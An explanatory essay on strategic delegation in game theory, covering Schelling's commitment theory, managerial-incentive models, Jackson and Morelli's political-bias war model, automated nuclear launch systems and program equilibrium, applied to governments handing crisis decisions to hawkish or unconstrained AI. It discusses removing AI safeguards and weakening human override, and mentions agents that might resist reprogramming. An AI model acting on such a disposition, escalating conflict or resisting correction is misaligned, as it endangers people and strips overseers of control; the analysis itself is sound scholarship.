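# Strategic delegation to hawkish or unconstrained AI as a commitment device

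## Choosing a delegate who is more willing to fight

Strategic delegation means giving a decision to an agent whose aims differ from one's own, so that rivals respond differently. The idea grew out of Cold War studies of bargaining and deterrence. Economists later applied it to firms, whose owners can sometimes gain by hiring managers with incentives unlike their own. In international politics, the agent has usually been a general, an ally or a negotiator. It could also be an AI system, and by the same reasoning a government might want that system to be more willing to fight than its own leaders are.

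In *The Strategy of Conflict*, first published in 1960, the economist Thomas Schelling (1980) observed that extortionists employ "thugs and sadists" to collect, and that a government may conspicuously hand authority to a military commander "of known motivation". Such delegates make threats more credible. If the victim refuses to pay, or the enemy attacks anyway, carrying out the threat would leave the employer worse off, so a sensible employer might let the matter drop. A victim who foresees this will call the bluff. A thug is more likely to follow through, because he does not mind the violence and may enjoy it. A calculating employer therefore has a reason to hire someone who calculates badly or has different values, which is why Schelling wrote that "it may also be rational for a player to select irrational partners or agents".

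His other examples are milder. A business passes the debts it is owed to a collection agency partly so that it cannot hear the debtors' pleas. He thought the American defence agreement with the Nationalist government of China partly served to shift the decision to respond towards someone whose resolve was less in doubt. Supporters of nuclear weapons for European governments argued openly that those governments might in some circumstances hesitate less than the United States, and that this would strengthen deterrence.

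### The game of chicken

The simplest model of such a contest is the game of chicken. Two drivers speed towards each other, and the one who swerves loses face. If neither swerves, both may die. Cold War strategists used the game to model nuclear crises. According to an article in the New Statesman, game theorists predicted that both players would swerve, since humiliation is better than death, though the risk of miscalculation remained.

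The two drivers now represent states A and B in a crisis. The table gives A's payoff first and B's second. The numbers are only illustrative.

| | B yields | B stands firm |
|---|---|---|
| A yields | 0, 0 | −1, +1 |
| A stands firm | +1, −1 | −10, −10 |

A should stand firm if B will yield, which gains A 1, and yield if B will stand firm, since yielding loses 1 and a collision loses 10. If A thinks B will stand firm with probability *p*, standing firm is worth (1 − *p*) − 10*p* to A and yielding is worth −*p*, so A should stand firm only if *p* is below one in ten. B faces the same calculation, so each player has a strong incentive to raise the other's estimate of the chance that it will stand firm.

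If A pulls off the steering wheel and throws it out of the window while B is watching, A can no longer yield. B will then lose 1 by yielding or 10 by colliding, so B yields. A gets +1 because it gave up the option to yield.

A delegate can commit A to standing firm, just as the missing wheel does. Suppose A hands the wheel to a driver who minds humiliation as much as A does (−1) but values a crash at only −0.5. That driver prefers to stand firm whether B yields (+1 against 0) or not (−0.5 against −1). B can work this out and yields. A would still lose 10 in a crash, but B can no longer exploit that. If B never learns who is driving, or has hired the same kind of driver, both sides stand firm and crash (the bottom right-hand cell).

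In Schelling's numerical example, a rival moves first and a third party may respond in place of the original player. Each cell below gives the payoffs of the original player, the rival and the third party, in that order.

| | Rival picks I | Rival picks II |
|---|---|---|
| Reply i | 5, 3, 2 | 0, 2, 1 |
| Reply ii | 0, 4, 1 | 1, 5, 0 |

If the original player keeps the reply, he will answer I with i (5 against 0) and II with ii (1 against 0). The rival foresees this and picks II, which gives him 5 instead of 3. The original player gets 1. Now suppose the original player has irreversibly handed the reply to the third party, who prefers i in both columns. The rival now gets 3 from I or 2 from II, so he picks I, and the original player gets 5. Even if the original player must pay the third party's 2 out of his own winnings, he keeps 3, still more than 1. The third party needs only different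 preferences, not a desire to cause harm, and the rival has to know what those preferences are.

### Threats, promises and commitments

The principal is the state or owner that hands over a decision, and the delegate is the person or machine that takes it. Commitment means giving up later choices so that others can rely on what one will do. In Schelling's exact formulation, a player commits himself by visibly and irreversibly reducing some of his own payoffs. In the chicken table, A could deposit a bond worth 10 that it would forfeit by yielding. A would then get −10 or −11 from yielding and would do better to stand firm whatever B did. Delegation differs from a bond because the choice then depends on the delegate's payoffs instead of the principal's.

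Credibility is how strongly a rival believes that one would carry out a threat or keep a promise. It depends heavily on resolve, the willingness to accept the losses and risks of conflict rather than give way. A principal who hires a bold delegate can gain credibility from the delegate's resolve.

Deterrence is the use of a threat to prevent an act, while compellence is the use of a threat to bring one about. Schelling explained the difference with cars in *The Art of Commitment*, a chapter of his 1966 book *Arms and Influence*. A driver who parks across the road is deterring, because he can sit there indefinitely and leave the decision to collide to someone else. A driver who wants the parked car to move has a harder task, because he must go so fast that he cannot stop in time and only the other driver can avert the crash. A compellent threat also needs a deadline and some way to convey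 how far the other side must go, since "Go back", unlike "Stop where you are", doesn't specify a distance.

Both kinds of threat need an assurance, an implied promise that the harm will not follow if the rival complies. "One more step and I shoot" deters only someone who believes he won't be shot if he stops. An aggressive delegate can make the threat more credible but the assurance less so. Prisoners fear a guard known for cruelty, but those who expect a beating whatever they do have little reason to behave.

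### What any such delegation requires

A hawkish delegate, whether a person or a computer program, gives the rival reason to act differently only if the rival can see the delegate's disposition, the principal cannot easily take the decision back, and the delegate actually makes the decision.

Announcing a commitment is not enough to make it visible. Schelling argued that a commitment the other side cannot observe and understand gives up flexibility needlessly. He imagined two people bargaining over a house by post, each able to make a binding final offer by signing a letter. If both sign before either letter arrives, they are bound to incompatible prices and there is no sale. Words also prove little, since a man can show that he has a loaded gun but cannot prove it by saying so. In 1959 the Soviet premier Nikita Khrushchev told the American diplomat Averell Harriman that if the West sent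 tanks to hold Berlin, "Our rockets will fly automatically". Schelling granted that the performance might intimidate somebody, but he supposed that Khrushchev may not have had missiles able to reach Washington at the time. A thug's record is evidence that he will fight, and a government that fields a hawkish machine would have to find comparable evidence of how the machine weighs the costs of war.

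A decision that the principal can easily reverse is a weak commitment. Schelling's house buyer bets a third party that he will pay no more than $16,000, but the seller can offer the third party a modest sum to cancel the bet and then reopen the bargaining. The buyer does better as the agent of a board of directors that has authorized $16,000 and cannot meet again for several months, provided the seller knows this. States find it harder to bind themselves. Schelling doubted that the United States could persuade the Soviet Union that it would carry out a disastrous threat, because the Soviets would expect Washington to reconsider and find a way to give them another chance. Delegation to software may also be easy to reverse. *An Economy of AI Agents*, a 2025 paper on markets in which AI systems act for people, notes that humans might try to reprogram the agents' preferences, but leaves open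 whether the agents would allow it. The principal's remaining power to stop, correct or replace the delegate is called the override. The easier it is to use, the more a rival will take account of the principal's own preferences.

The last requirement concerns who makes the decision in a crisis. If a president must approve every shot, the enemy will judge the president's willingness to fight, however fierce the officer who asks for approval. During the 1964 American presidential campaign, some people proposed letting theatre commanders use nuclear weapons on their own authority. Schelling wrote that part of the motive was to replace civilian hesitancy with military boldness, or at least to make it look that way to the enemy. In a crisis, real delegation differs greatly from the appearance of it. Some modelling suggests that real delegation to machines does bind people. *Social physics in the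 age of artificial intelligence* (2026), a review that covers work on delegating choices to autonomous agents, concludes that such delegation seems to work as a behavioural commitment because participants cannot change course during the game, so their emotional reactions to the other players matter less. In one simulation where players could delegate or play for themselves, choosing a ready-made agent did best in the long run. These are stylized games, though, and the review also reports that delegation can lead to more selfish behaviour and even cheating.

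### Fixed rules, aggressive aims and missing restrictions

People who speak of "unleashing" military AI may mean any of three different kinds of machine. Schelling distinguished the human versions of two of them when he wrote about bargaining agents. An agent may carry instructions that nobody can change in time, like a messenger with a final offer. Or he may have incentives of his own, like a motor insurer that will sue where the insured driver would settle, because the insurer has a reputation to protect in later accidents.

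The messenger corresponds to an automated threat, which a machine carries out by a fixed rule once a stated condition is met. Such a machine needs no aims. Governments have long written such rules for people to follow. *Designing Signals for Deterrence* (2026) cites the American DEFCON system of alert levels, which ties each level of threat to actions chosen in advance. It suggests that a government could set up automated systems to assess its own resolve, translate that resolve into costly actions and carry them out.

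The insurer corresponds to a hawkish AI, whose aims or trained dispositions put less weight on the costs of conflict than its principal does. The AI may still decide against fighting, so a rival has to estimate how it will choose. Dispositions of this kind can vary between systems of similar ability. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) describes a 2024 experiment in which populations of language models with similar initial capabilities played a cooperation game over several generations. GPT-4 agents cooperated about 70% of the time at first and less often later, while Gemini agents often stayed below 60%. The same work warns against cultivating vengefulness in machines. Willingness to punish can sustain cooperation, but vengefulness is a crude way to get it, and punishments carefully matched to the offence would do less needless damage.

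An unconstrained AI is one whose developers or users have removed its safeguards, whatever its aims. Safeguards are limits on what a system may do regardless of what it is pursuing, such as trained refusals, bans on certain uses and requirements that a human approve certain acts. Alignment is the work of getting a system to pursue what its principal intends. A cautious system may avoid fighting even without safeguards, and a hawkish one may still need many human approvals before it can act. Removing safeguards therefore shows a rival that the system faces fewer limits, but not that it prefers to fight, and in the chicken table B yielded because of the driver's preferences.

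The ordinary meaning of alignment also fits a deliberately hawkish AI poorly, because the principal now wants the AI to be ready to do something later that the principal would by then prefer to avoid.

### Which decisions a state might hand over

The candidates run from a single shot to the conduct of a whole crisis:

- whether a drone fires on a target it has found
- when missile defences or cyber defences respond, and whether they strike back at the source
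- when forces go on alert, mobilize or move towards a border
- what signals to send to the other side, and which options to put before a leader
- whether to retaliate after an attack, up to and including the use of nuclear weapons
- what terms to demand, accept or refuse in crisis bargaining.

*Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* (2025) lists a similar range of points at which deterrence succeeds or fails: weapons, situational awareness, scenario planning, messaging and decision support. Strategic delegation matters most where the rival can still choose how to respond. A drone that picks targets during a battle may be useful because it is fast, and the enemy may never consider how hawkish it is. In crisis bargaining, by contrast, the whole benefit of a hawkish delegate comes from what the other side expects it to do.

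Some theorists hold that a state which appoints a more aggressive delegate wins better terms, because the rival concedes more to avoid a fight. Others emphasise automation itself, since a leader can relent at the last moment and a machine may not. *Out of the Loop Again* (2025), an experimental study of automated nuclear threats, concludes that such threats may tie leaders' hands but also heighten threat perceptions and, in some cases, increase fear of accidental escalation. Sceptics reply that appointing a delegate creates no commitment if the rival cannot inspect it or the state can quietly replace it. Another objection is that, even if the commitment works, each side may be worse off when both make it than if neither had. There is also a case for an obedient machine that is slow to escalate, because a state must be able to call off a threat as well as make one.

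## The case that an aggressive delegate wins better terms

In the game of chicken each side either yields or stands firm, but in most disputes a state can give up a little or a lot to avoid a fight. An aggressive delegate can still help its principal in such disputes if the rival concedes more to the delegate than it would have to the principal. Two mathematical models show this most clearly, one of two firms that share a market and the other of two countries that may go to war.

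### Two firms and a sales bonus

In the 1980s several economists asked why owners who care only about profit might reward their managers for something else. John Vickers published a model of this in 1985, and Fershtman and Judd (1987), in *Equilibrium Incentives in Oligopoly*, and Sklivas (1987), in *The Strategic Choice of Managerial Incentives*, followed with similar ones. In these models, each owner first decides how to pay a manager. The managers, who know each other's contracts, then simultaneously choose how much to produce.

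Suppose the two firms sell the same product, production costs nothing, and the price is 12 minus their total output. If a firm makes *q* units and its rival makes *r*, the firm earns *q* × (12 − *q* − *r*), and its best output is (12 − *r*)/2. Two profit-seeking firms therefore make 4 units each, because 4 is each firm's best output when the other makes 4. The price is then 4, and each firm earns 16.

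Firm 1 would earn more if it could bind itself to make 6 units. Firm 2 would then do best to make 3, the price would be 3, and firm 1 would earn 18 while firm 2 earned 9. But the owner of firm 1 cannot get this result just by announcing an output of 6. If firm 2 did cut back to 3, firm 1 would do best to make only 4.5 units, which would earn it 20.25. Firm 2 can foresee this, so it ignores the announcement and both firms make 4.

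A manager can solve the owner's problem. *The bargaining-sales-delegation game*, by Fanti, Gori and Sodini, describes Vickers's version of the contract, in which the manager's reward depends on profit plus a bonus for each unit sold. With a bonus of *b* per unit, the manager's best output rises to (12 + *b* − *r*)/2. If the bonus is 3 and firm 2 makes 3 units, that comes to 6, so the manager wants to make the 6 units that the owner could only announce. Firm 2 knows about the bonus and cuts its output to 3, because any other amount would earn it less.

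A bonus of 3 is best for the owner. When firm 2 seeks only profit, a bonus of *b* leads firm 1 to make 4 + 2*b*/3 units and firm 2 to make 4 − *b*/3, and the price falls to 4 − *b*/3. Firm 1 then earns (4 + 2*b*/3) × (4 − *b*/3), which is highest when *b* is 3. A larger bonus would still make firm 2 produce less, but firm 1 would lose more from the lower price than it gained from selling more units.

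A bonus of 3 on each of 6 units comes to 18, which seems to leave the owner with nothing. Fershtman and Judd avoid this problem by combining the bonus with a fixed sum. The owner sets the fixed sum so that the manager's total pay matches what he could expect to earn elsewhere. The bonus then changes what the manager does without raising the expected wage bill.

If both owners can hire managers in this way, each owner's best bonus is 3 minus a quarter of the bonus the other offers. Both settle on 2.4, and each manager produces 4.8 units.

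| | Outputs of firms 1 and 2 | Price | Profits of firms 1 and 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither manager has a bonus | 4, 4 | 4 | 16, 16 |
| Only firm 1's manager has one | 6, 3 | 3 | 18, 9 |
| Both managers have one | 4.8, 4.8 | 2.4 | 11.52, 11.52 |

These figures are calculated for one simple market, but they agree with the general formulas Fershtman and Judd derived for firms with equal costs. Both owners do worse in the last row than in the first, but neither can safely refuse to offer a bonus. An owner who offered none while the rival paid 2.4 would sell 3.2 units and earn 10.24, and the rival would earn 17.92. Fanti and colleagues call the sales bonus a dominant strategy, meaning an owner gains from it whatever the other owner does.

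Fershtman and Judd's contract, which rewards the manager for a weighted mix of profit and sales revenue, is closer to a hawkish delegate. Revenue ignores costs, so a manager with some weight on revenue acts as if production were cheaper than it is. (If production costs nothing, revenue and profit are the same and the contract has no effect, which is why the example above uses a bonus per unit.) Suppose each unit costs 3 and the price is 15 minus total output, which leaves the same profits to compete for as before. Their formula then puts a weight of only 0.2 on profit, so the manager acts as if each unit cost 0.6 instead of 3. The difference of 2.4 equals the bonus in the last row of the table. The owner still bears the full cost but has gained by handing the decision to someone who gives that cost less weight.

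### When the rival gives way

A Stackelberg leader is a firm that commits to its output first and leaves the other to adjust. Fershtman and Judd observed that a known contract makes each owner a Stackelberg leader towards the other firm's manager. The advantage depends on how that manager adjusts. In the example, outputs are strategic substitutes, which means that when one firm makes more, the other does best to make less.

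The advice changes if the rival responds to aggression with aggression. Fershtman and Judd also studied firms that sell somewhat different products and compete by setting prices. A price cut by one firm then leads the other to cut its price too, so the firms' choices are strategic complements. Each owner therefore wants a manager less aggressive than the owner would be, and penalizes sales so that the manager charges more. The rival raises its price too, and both firms earn more than they would have without the contracts. Sklivas likewise found that managers end up closer to collusion when they compete on price and closer to perfect competition when they compete on quantity. A hawkish delegate therefore helps a state only in disputes where the rival responds to pressure by giving way.

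The rival must also be free to give way. Fershtman and Judd considered an owner who orders a manager to produce the ordinary amount, 4 units in the example. The other firm can't change that output by hiring an aggressive manager, so its best reply is to make 4 as well. They argued that owners would usually avoid such rigid orders when demand or costs are uncertain, because they want a manager who can adapt. But a state would gain nothing by appointing a hawk against a rival that has already bound itself to a fixed rule.

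The number of competitors matters too. Fershtman and Judd proved that owners go back to rewarding profit alone as more firms enter the market. A monopolist also has no reason to reward anything else, since it has no rival to influence. Hiring an aggressive manager makes strategic sense only when there are a few competitors and each noticeably affects the others, as is usually the case in confrontations between great powers.

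Irwin (1991) found a historical example in the rivalry between the Dutch and the English for the East India trade. The charter of the Dutch monopoly company contained an incentive scheme for its managers, and Irwin concluded that it made the Dutch the Stackelberg leader. Using trade data from around 1620, he estimated that the scheme earned them more than plain profit-seeking would have. But he assumed the duopoly model in making this estimate, so it is weaker evidence on whether English merchants held back because of how the Dutch paid their managers.

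*Strategic Delegation in Experimental Markets* (2000) reported less favourable results from the laboratory. Owners chose between a contract that rewarded only profit and one that added a sales bonus. Theory predicted that they would choose the bonus, but they rarely did. Their caution was reasonable. An owner gains from an aggressive manager only if the other manager concedes enough, and the owners could not count on this because managers did not play as predicted when only one of them had a bonus.

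### Political bias and the price of peace

*Political Bias and War* (Jackson and Morelli, 2007) applies similar reasoning to countries. A leader's share of the gains from war may differ from their share of the risks. Political bias is the leader's ratio of gains to risks, divided by the country's ratio. An unbiased leader has a bias of 1. A ruler who controls a tenth of the nation's wealth but would receive three tenths of the spoils has a bias of 3. The gains can also be non-monetary, such as power for a general or re-election for a president. Bias can be below 1, for example if a leader would lose office after a defeat.

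In the model, war costs each country a fraction *C* of its wealth, whoever wins. The winner also takes a fraction *G* of the loser's wealth. A leader with bias *B*, whose country has a chance *p* of winning, wants war if

*B* × *p* × *G* × (rival's wealth) > [*C* + (1 − *p*) × *G*] × (own wealth).

The left side is what the leader expects to win, multiplied by the bias, and the right side is what the country expects to lose from the fighting and from the chance of defeat. War happens if either leader wants it, unless the other country can buy him off with a transfer. Jackson and Morelli define transfers broadly to include the eighteenth-century partitions of Poland, trade concessions, the replacement of ministers, and the 1979 exchange of land for peace between Israel and Egypt.

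In the paper's fifth example, two countries each have wealth of 100 and an even chance of winning a war. War costs each country 10% of its wealth, and the winner takes 40% of the loser's. Each country can therefore expect to gain 20 (half of 40) and lose 30 (10 from the fighting plus half of 40 from possible defeat). A leader with bias *B* wants war if 20*B* is more than 30, so *B* must be above 1.5. Ordinary citizens count gains and losses equally, so they expect war to leave them with 100 + 20 − 30 = 90 and would pay up to 10 to avoid it.

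A biased leader can be worth more to those citizens than an unbiased one because he has to be paid to keep the peace. He values war at 20*B* − 30. He also gives extra weight to whatever the other country hands over, so a transfer of *t* is worth *Bt* to him. He accepts peace once *Bt* is at least 20*B* − 30, and the smallest transfer that will satisfy him is

20 − 30/*B*.

This is zero at a bias of 1.5, 5 at a bias of 2, 8 at 2.5 and 10 at 3. Above 3, the leader demands more than the other country's citizens would pay, so the countries go to war.

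Jackson and Morelli work through biases of 1 and 3. The next table uses 2.5 instead of 3. Its figures follow from the paper's formulas but do not appear in the paper. Each cell gives the expected wealth of country 1's citizens, then that of country 2's.

| | Country 2's leader has bias 1 | Country 2's leader has bias 2.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Country 1's leader has bias 1 | 100, 100 | 92, 108 |
| Country 1's leader has bias 2.5 | 108, 92 | 90, 90 |

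If country 2 has an unbiased leader, the citizens of country 1 gain 8 by appointing the hawk. Country 2 would rather pay than fight, since paying leaves it with 92 and fighting with 90. No war takes place, so the citizens of country 1 don't bear the consequences of their leader's taste for it. If both countries appoint hawks, both leaders want war and no transfer can prevent it. The payoffs are ranked as in the game of chicken.

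At the paper's bias of 3, the transfer is 10. The hawk's country gets 110, and the other gets 90 whether it pays or fights. Jackson and Morelli assume that it pays. They say that if neither country chooses at random, the only stable outcomes are those in which one country has the biased leader and the other doesn't. But a country facing a leader with a bias of 3 would lose nothing by appointing one too, because it would still expect 90. A slightly lower bias gives the other side a definite reason to yield.

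The same reasoning applies to an AI that makes the decision. A leader with a bias of 2.5 makes the same choices as someone who counts gains in full but each unit of loss as only 0.4, since 20 − 30 × 0.4 is again 8. A hawkish AI could in principle weigh gains and losses this way.

However, the machine would have to discount more than the destruction. Suppose it ignored the 10 lost in the fighting but cared as much as the citizens do about what the two countries might take from each other. It would then value war at 20 − 20 = 0 and accept peace without payment. It would be more useful for defence, because it would also refuse to pay anything to avoid a war.

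### Choosing the leader in advance

The example suggests that countries have a reason to choose hawks, and Jackson and Morelli's Proposition 5 generalizes this. Two countries choose their leaders' biases at the same time, and each has some chance of winning a war. If a transfer can prevent war, the country making it gives the smallest amount that will. Jackson and Morelli look for equilibria, in which neither country's citizens could gain by changing only their own leader.

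They prove that there is always an equilibrium without war. In every such equilibrium, at least one leader has a bias above 1 and neither has a bias below 1. Two unbiased leaders are not an equilibrium, because either country could appoint a hawk and collect a transfer. A leader with a bias below 1 doesn't help his country, because he could only change the outcome by paying more for peace than the citizens think it is worth.

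Both leaders may be hawkish in a peaceful equilibrium. Jackson and Morelli give a formula for all the pairs of biases that avoid war, and for the fifth example it gives pairs such as these (the arithmetic is not in the paper):

| Bias of the country that pays | Bias of the country that receives | Transfer | Payer's and receiver's wealth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 10 | 90, 110 |
| 1.2 | 2.14 | 6 | 94, 106 |
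| 1.4 | 1.67 | 2 | 98, 102 |
| 1.5 | 1.5 | 0 | 100, 100 |

A mildly hawkish leader protects the country making concessions. An unbiased leader would give up as much as 10, but a leader with a bias of 1.2 would fight rather than give up more than 6. The rival therefore does best to choose a more moderate leader and ask for less. In the last row, the two leaders are equally hawkish and neither country concedes anything. So a government that doesn't want to extract concessions could still want a somewhat hawkish delegate, to avoid making them.

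If one country chooses first and the other sees the choice, the first country gets the outcome it likes best. In the example, it appoints a leader with a bias of 3 and receives 10. Jackson and Morelli compare this country to a Stackelberg leader, like the firm that makes 6 units while its rival makes 3. They also describe their model as a delegation game, citing Fershtman and Judd. The first state to field a visibly hawkish AI would have the same advantage.

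Proposition 5 does allow equilibria that end in war. In the fifth example, this happens if both countries choose a bias above 3, because the payment needed to prevent war would then be more than either country's citizens would accept. Jackson and Morelli consider these equilibria less plausible, since each country chooses an extreme leader only because it expects the other to do so.

Weaker countries may have the most to gain. Suppose country 1 has wealth of only 50 while country 2 still has 100, each country's chance of winning equals its share of their combined wealth, and the other numbers stay the same. War would still cost country 2's citizens 10 on average, so they would pay up to 10 to prevent it. A leader of country 1 with a bias of 5.5 would demand the full 10, a fifth of his country's wealth. If the richer country appointed the hawk instead, it could get at most 5. These figures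 are again calculated from the paper's formulas, but Jackson and Morelli make the general point that a poor country with a biased leader can extract transfers, and they thought some interpretations of North Korea's behaviour fitted it.

A model of a single bargain may be too simple, because leaders and their reputations last. Krainin and Slinkman (2017), in *Bargaining with a biased autocrat*, extended the model over time by giving a country a long-lived leader whose bias may differ from its own. They found that a country able to select its leader will always select one biased towards war, which is a stronger result than Proposition 5, where only one of the two countries must do so. In their model, war sometimes comes only after a long delay, and when power is uneven, a country may choose an aggressive leader who eventually takes it to war. Krainin and Slinkman suggest that particularly disadvantaged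 rebel groups might choose such leaders to negotiate with a government.

In the simplest version of the argument for hawkish delegates, the delegate wins concessions and never has to fight. In Krainin and Slinkman's model, however, a country may knowingly accept some risk of war because it expects better terms in the meantime. Choosing a hawkish delegate may therefore make sense even if it sometimes leads to war, depending on how the losses from those wars compare with the concessions gained before them.

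### The assumptions that carry the result

A hawkish delegate gains nothing if the rival cannot make concessions. Jackson and Morelli show that without transfers, citizens always prefer an unbiased leader, because the leader then decides only whether to go to war, and any decision a biased leader makes differently is worse for the citizens. A hawkish delegate is thus more useful in a dispute over a border or a tariff, which the sides can adjust by degrees, than in one where no partial concession is possible. Jackson and Morelli acknowledge that direct evidence of transfers that prevented wars is hard to find, because historians and statisticians have mostly studied the wars that happened.

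The rival must also know the delegate's bias before it decides what to offer. In the example, if country 2 wrongly believed that it faced an unbiased leader, it would offer nothing, and the hawk would start a war that left both countries with 90. Fershtman and Judd similarly assume that managers know each other's contracts. They argue that firms seldom change these contracts, that managers would learn each other's incentives by competing repeatedly, and that each owner would want its own manager's incentives to be widely known. States have the same motive to publicize a hawkish delegate, but they have fewer opportunities to demonstrate its bias because two countries face crises less often than firms compete.

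Both sides must be able to rely on the bargain as well. Jackson and Morelli's main results assume that a country which accepts a transfer will keep the peace afterwards. International organizations might enforce this, or a country might keep its word so that others will pay it in future. Without such enforcement, a hawk who has received 8 may still attack. With a bias of 2.5 and even odds he would do so in the fifth example. The transfer would have to reach 16 before he preferred peace, because he would still be able to seize part of what the other side had left. Country 2 would pay only 10, so there would be war. A milder hawk, with a bias of up to 2, could still be satisfied by a payment of 10 or less. (Jackson and Morelli give the general condition, and these numbers apply it.)

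The problem can be worse if the concession strengthens the hawk's country, as territory might. In another of Jackson and Morelli's examples, a transfer of 10 raises the receiving country's chance of victory from one half to three quarters, and its leader then wants to attack. A transfer of 8 barely changes the odds and keeps the peace. They cite the Munich Agreement of 1938 as a notable case in which appeasement failed because the parties could not commit themselves, which is again the problem of assurance.

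In Jackson and Morelli's model, commitment also depends on leaders and their biases staying the same. A new leader might not honour the old agreement, although he could do so to protect the country's reputation. For an AI, the equivalent of a new leader would be a new version with different dispositions, or an override by officials who wanted more than the AI had agreed to accept.

Finally, the two sides need to agree on the odds and the stakes. Suppose that country 2 mistakenly puts its chance of winning at 60% when it is really 50%. It then expects to have 98 after a war and will pay no more than 2 to avoid one. A leader with a bias of 2.5 still demands 8, so a threat that would have been profitable leads to war instead. When Jackson and Morelli make the spoils uncertain at the time the countries choose their leaders, choosing a hawk sometimes leads to war too. Liu (2021), in *Domestic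 Constraints in Crisis Bargaining*, later studied how political bias, together with audience costs (the political damage a leader suffers at home for backing down), affects the chances of a peaceful agreement. He used mechanism design, a method for working out which agreements are possible when each side knows things that the other does not.

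## The case that a machine commits a state more firmly than a human can

A hawkish leader or general can still back down when the time comes to carry out a threat. He may fear for his own life, or decide that revenge is pointless once his country has already lost. Some writers therefore think a machine would be a firmer delegate. It has no life to lose, and it can act after an attack has killed the government or before anyone has time to intervene. Its makers can also specify in advance exactly what will trigger it.

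### Removing the last human choice

The political scientists Schwartz and Horowitz (2025), in *Out of the Loop*, apply this argument to nuclear weapons. A nuclear threat is hard to believe when the enemy could strike back, because carrying it out would be close to suicide. States have tried several ways to make such threats more believable. Leaders can make them in public, so that backing down would damage them at home. They can also put missiles on hair-trigger alert, act as if they were mad, or let officers launch on their own authority, as American presidents from Eisenhower to Reagan did in various circumstances. Schwartz and Horowitz note that, barring a mechanical failure, each method still depends on a person deciding to launch. A president may accept humiliation to avoid nuclear war, and an officer with the authority to launch may choose not to.

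Schelling's solution was the "threat that leaves something to chance". A mountaineer roped to another cannot credibly threaten to jump. He can instead move towards the edge, where both might slip, but he can still step back whenever he likes.

An automated launch system would leave less to human choice. A computer doesn't factor in the consequences of nuclear war unless someone programs it to, so Schwartz and Horowitz argue that a leader who switches on such a system commits himself more firmly than he could by the older methods. They predicted that rivals would find threats backed by the system more believable and would be more willing to back down, which their survey experiments partly confirmed. They also predicted that rivals would want to spend more on their armed forces.

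The argument applies better to a fixed rule than to a hawkish AI, which will ignore the costs of war only if it was trained to.

The Soviet Union came closest to building such a machine with its Dead Hand system, also known as Perimeter. Once switched on, the system used radiation, seismic and air pressure sensors to look for a nuclear explosion on Soviet territory. If it detected one, it checked whether it could still communicate with the leadership. If it could not, it passed the authority to launch to a junior official in a protected bunker. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* describes the system as automatic and largely irrevocable, but according to Schwartz and Horowitz, a human would still have made the final decision. Dead Hand therefore shows that the Soviet government wanted to be able to retaliate even if its leaders were killed, but it does not show that the government trusted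 a machine to do so.

Dead Hand was defensive, and two American writers, Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin, have proposed that the United States build its own version. An aggressor could also use the technology. In *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot*, Schwartz and Horowitz (2026) give the example of a Russia that invades Estonia and sets its missiles to launch if its sensors detect NATO intervening. They think most leaders would refuse to go that far. They expect the temptation to be greatest for a state that fears losing its leadership to a first strike or is losing a conventional war, especially if AI has made such wars faster.

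Schelling imagined a "little black box" that would start a war automatically if the rival took a specified step. Johnson (2023) explains in *Nuclear Brinkmanship in AI-Enabled Warfare* that a rival who knows about the box has less reason to test the other side's intentions, because those intentions no longer affect what happens. He adds that a leader might lose less prestige by backing down from a machine than by giving way to another leader. But Johnson thinks the dangers outweigh any gains in bargaining, since a false alarm or a cyberattack could also set off the box.

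### Programs that read each other

A written rule can support promises as well as threats. If each side can read the other's rule, the two rules can refer to each other, and both sides may then keep an agreement they would otherwise break.

Suppose two states must each decide, simultaneously and only once, whether to mobilize. Each gets 3 if both hold back and 1 if both mobilize. If only one mobilizes, it gets 5 and the other gets 0. Each state does better by mobilizing, whatever the other does (5 instead of 3 if the other holds back, 1 instead of 0 if the other mobilizes). So both mobilize and get 1, although both would prefer 3. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

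Suppose each state hands the decision to a program that receives the other program's code before it acts. *Program Equilibrium* (Tennenholtz, 2004) uses the fact that a program is both a set of instructions and a file that others can read. Its solution to the dilemma is a program that holds back if the other program has the same code and mobilizes otherwise. The table shows how this "copy-checker" does against two simpler programs.

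| | Copy-checker | Always mobilize | Always hold back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copy-checker | 3, 3 | 1, 1 | 5, 0 |
| Always mobilize | 1, 1 | 1, 1 | 5, 0 |
| Always hold back | 0, 5 | 0, 5 | 3, 3 |

If both states submit the copy-checker, each gets 3. A state that switched to any other program would face a rival that mobilized, and could get no more than 1. The two copy-checkers are therefore a program equilibrium, a pair of programs where neither side can gain by submitting a different one. Two programs that always mobilize are also an equilibrium, so readable code makes cooperation possible but does not guarantee it.

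The idea predates its name, and *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium* (2022) traces the copy-checker back to work by McAfee in 1984 and Howard in 1988. Howard showed that a program can recognize itself. He wrote one in BASIC that printed "Same Program" when given its own code and "Different Program" when given anything else, according to a later paper also titled *Program equilibrium*.

This works only if each program can read the code the other will actually run, nobody can change that code afterwards, and both programs are certain to reach a decision. Requiring an exact match is also fragile, because two copy-checkers that differed by a single blank line would mobilize against each other. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) discusses a sturdier program, which cooperates only if it can find a proof, within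 a set length, that the other program will cooperate with it. Critch and colleagues proved in 2022 that two of these programs do cooperate if the permitted proofs are long enough, even though each needs a proof about the other before it can cooperate.

Duclaux and colleagues call full transparency a strong assumption. In practice, an outsider may only be able to question an AI system, or may know nothing except which company made it. In their experiments with the prisoner's dilemma, programs cooperated more when they could learn more about each other. Rival armed forces would probably start with little knowledge of each other's systems, since Schwartz and Horowitz expect states to keep launch code secret in case an enemy finds a weakness in it.

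Readable code can also favor a side whose program never yields. In the game of chicken, suppose A submits a program that stands firm whatever code it reads. B submits one that yields if the other program is certain to stand firm, and otherwise stands firm. A gains 1 and B loses 1. Yielding is B's best reply, and A wins because its program ignores B's. Each side would like to submit the program that ignores the other, but if both do, both lose 10.

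### The race to commit first

In *The "Commitment Races" problem* (2019), the AI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo considers agents that choose actions entirely by their expected consequences. Such an agent will threaten others whenever it expects them to give in, and will itself give in to credible threats unless it worries that doing so will invite more. When two such agents interact, the first to make a binding commitment can therefore control what the other does, so each has a reason to commit first.

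In Kokotajlo's sense, an agent commits "first" if the other agent learns of its commitment while still free to adapt, not if it commits earlier by the clock. If each commits before hearing of the other's commitment, neither gains an advantage, as with the two letters in Schelling's house sale.

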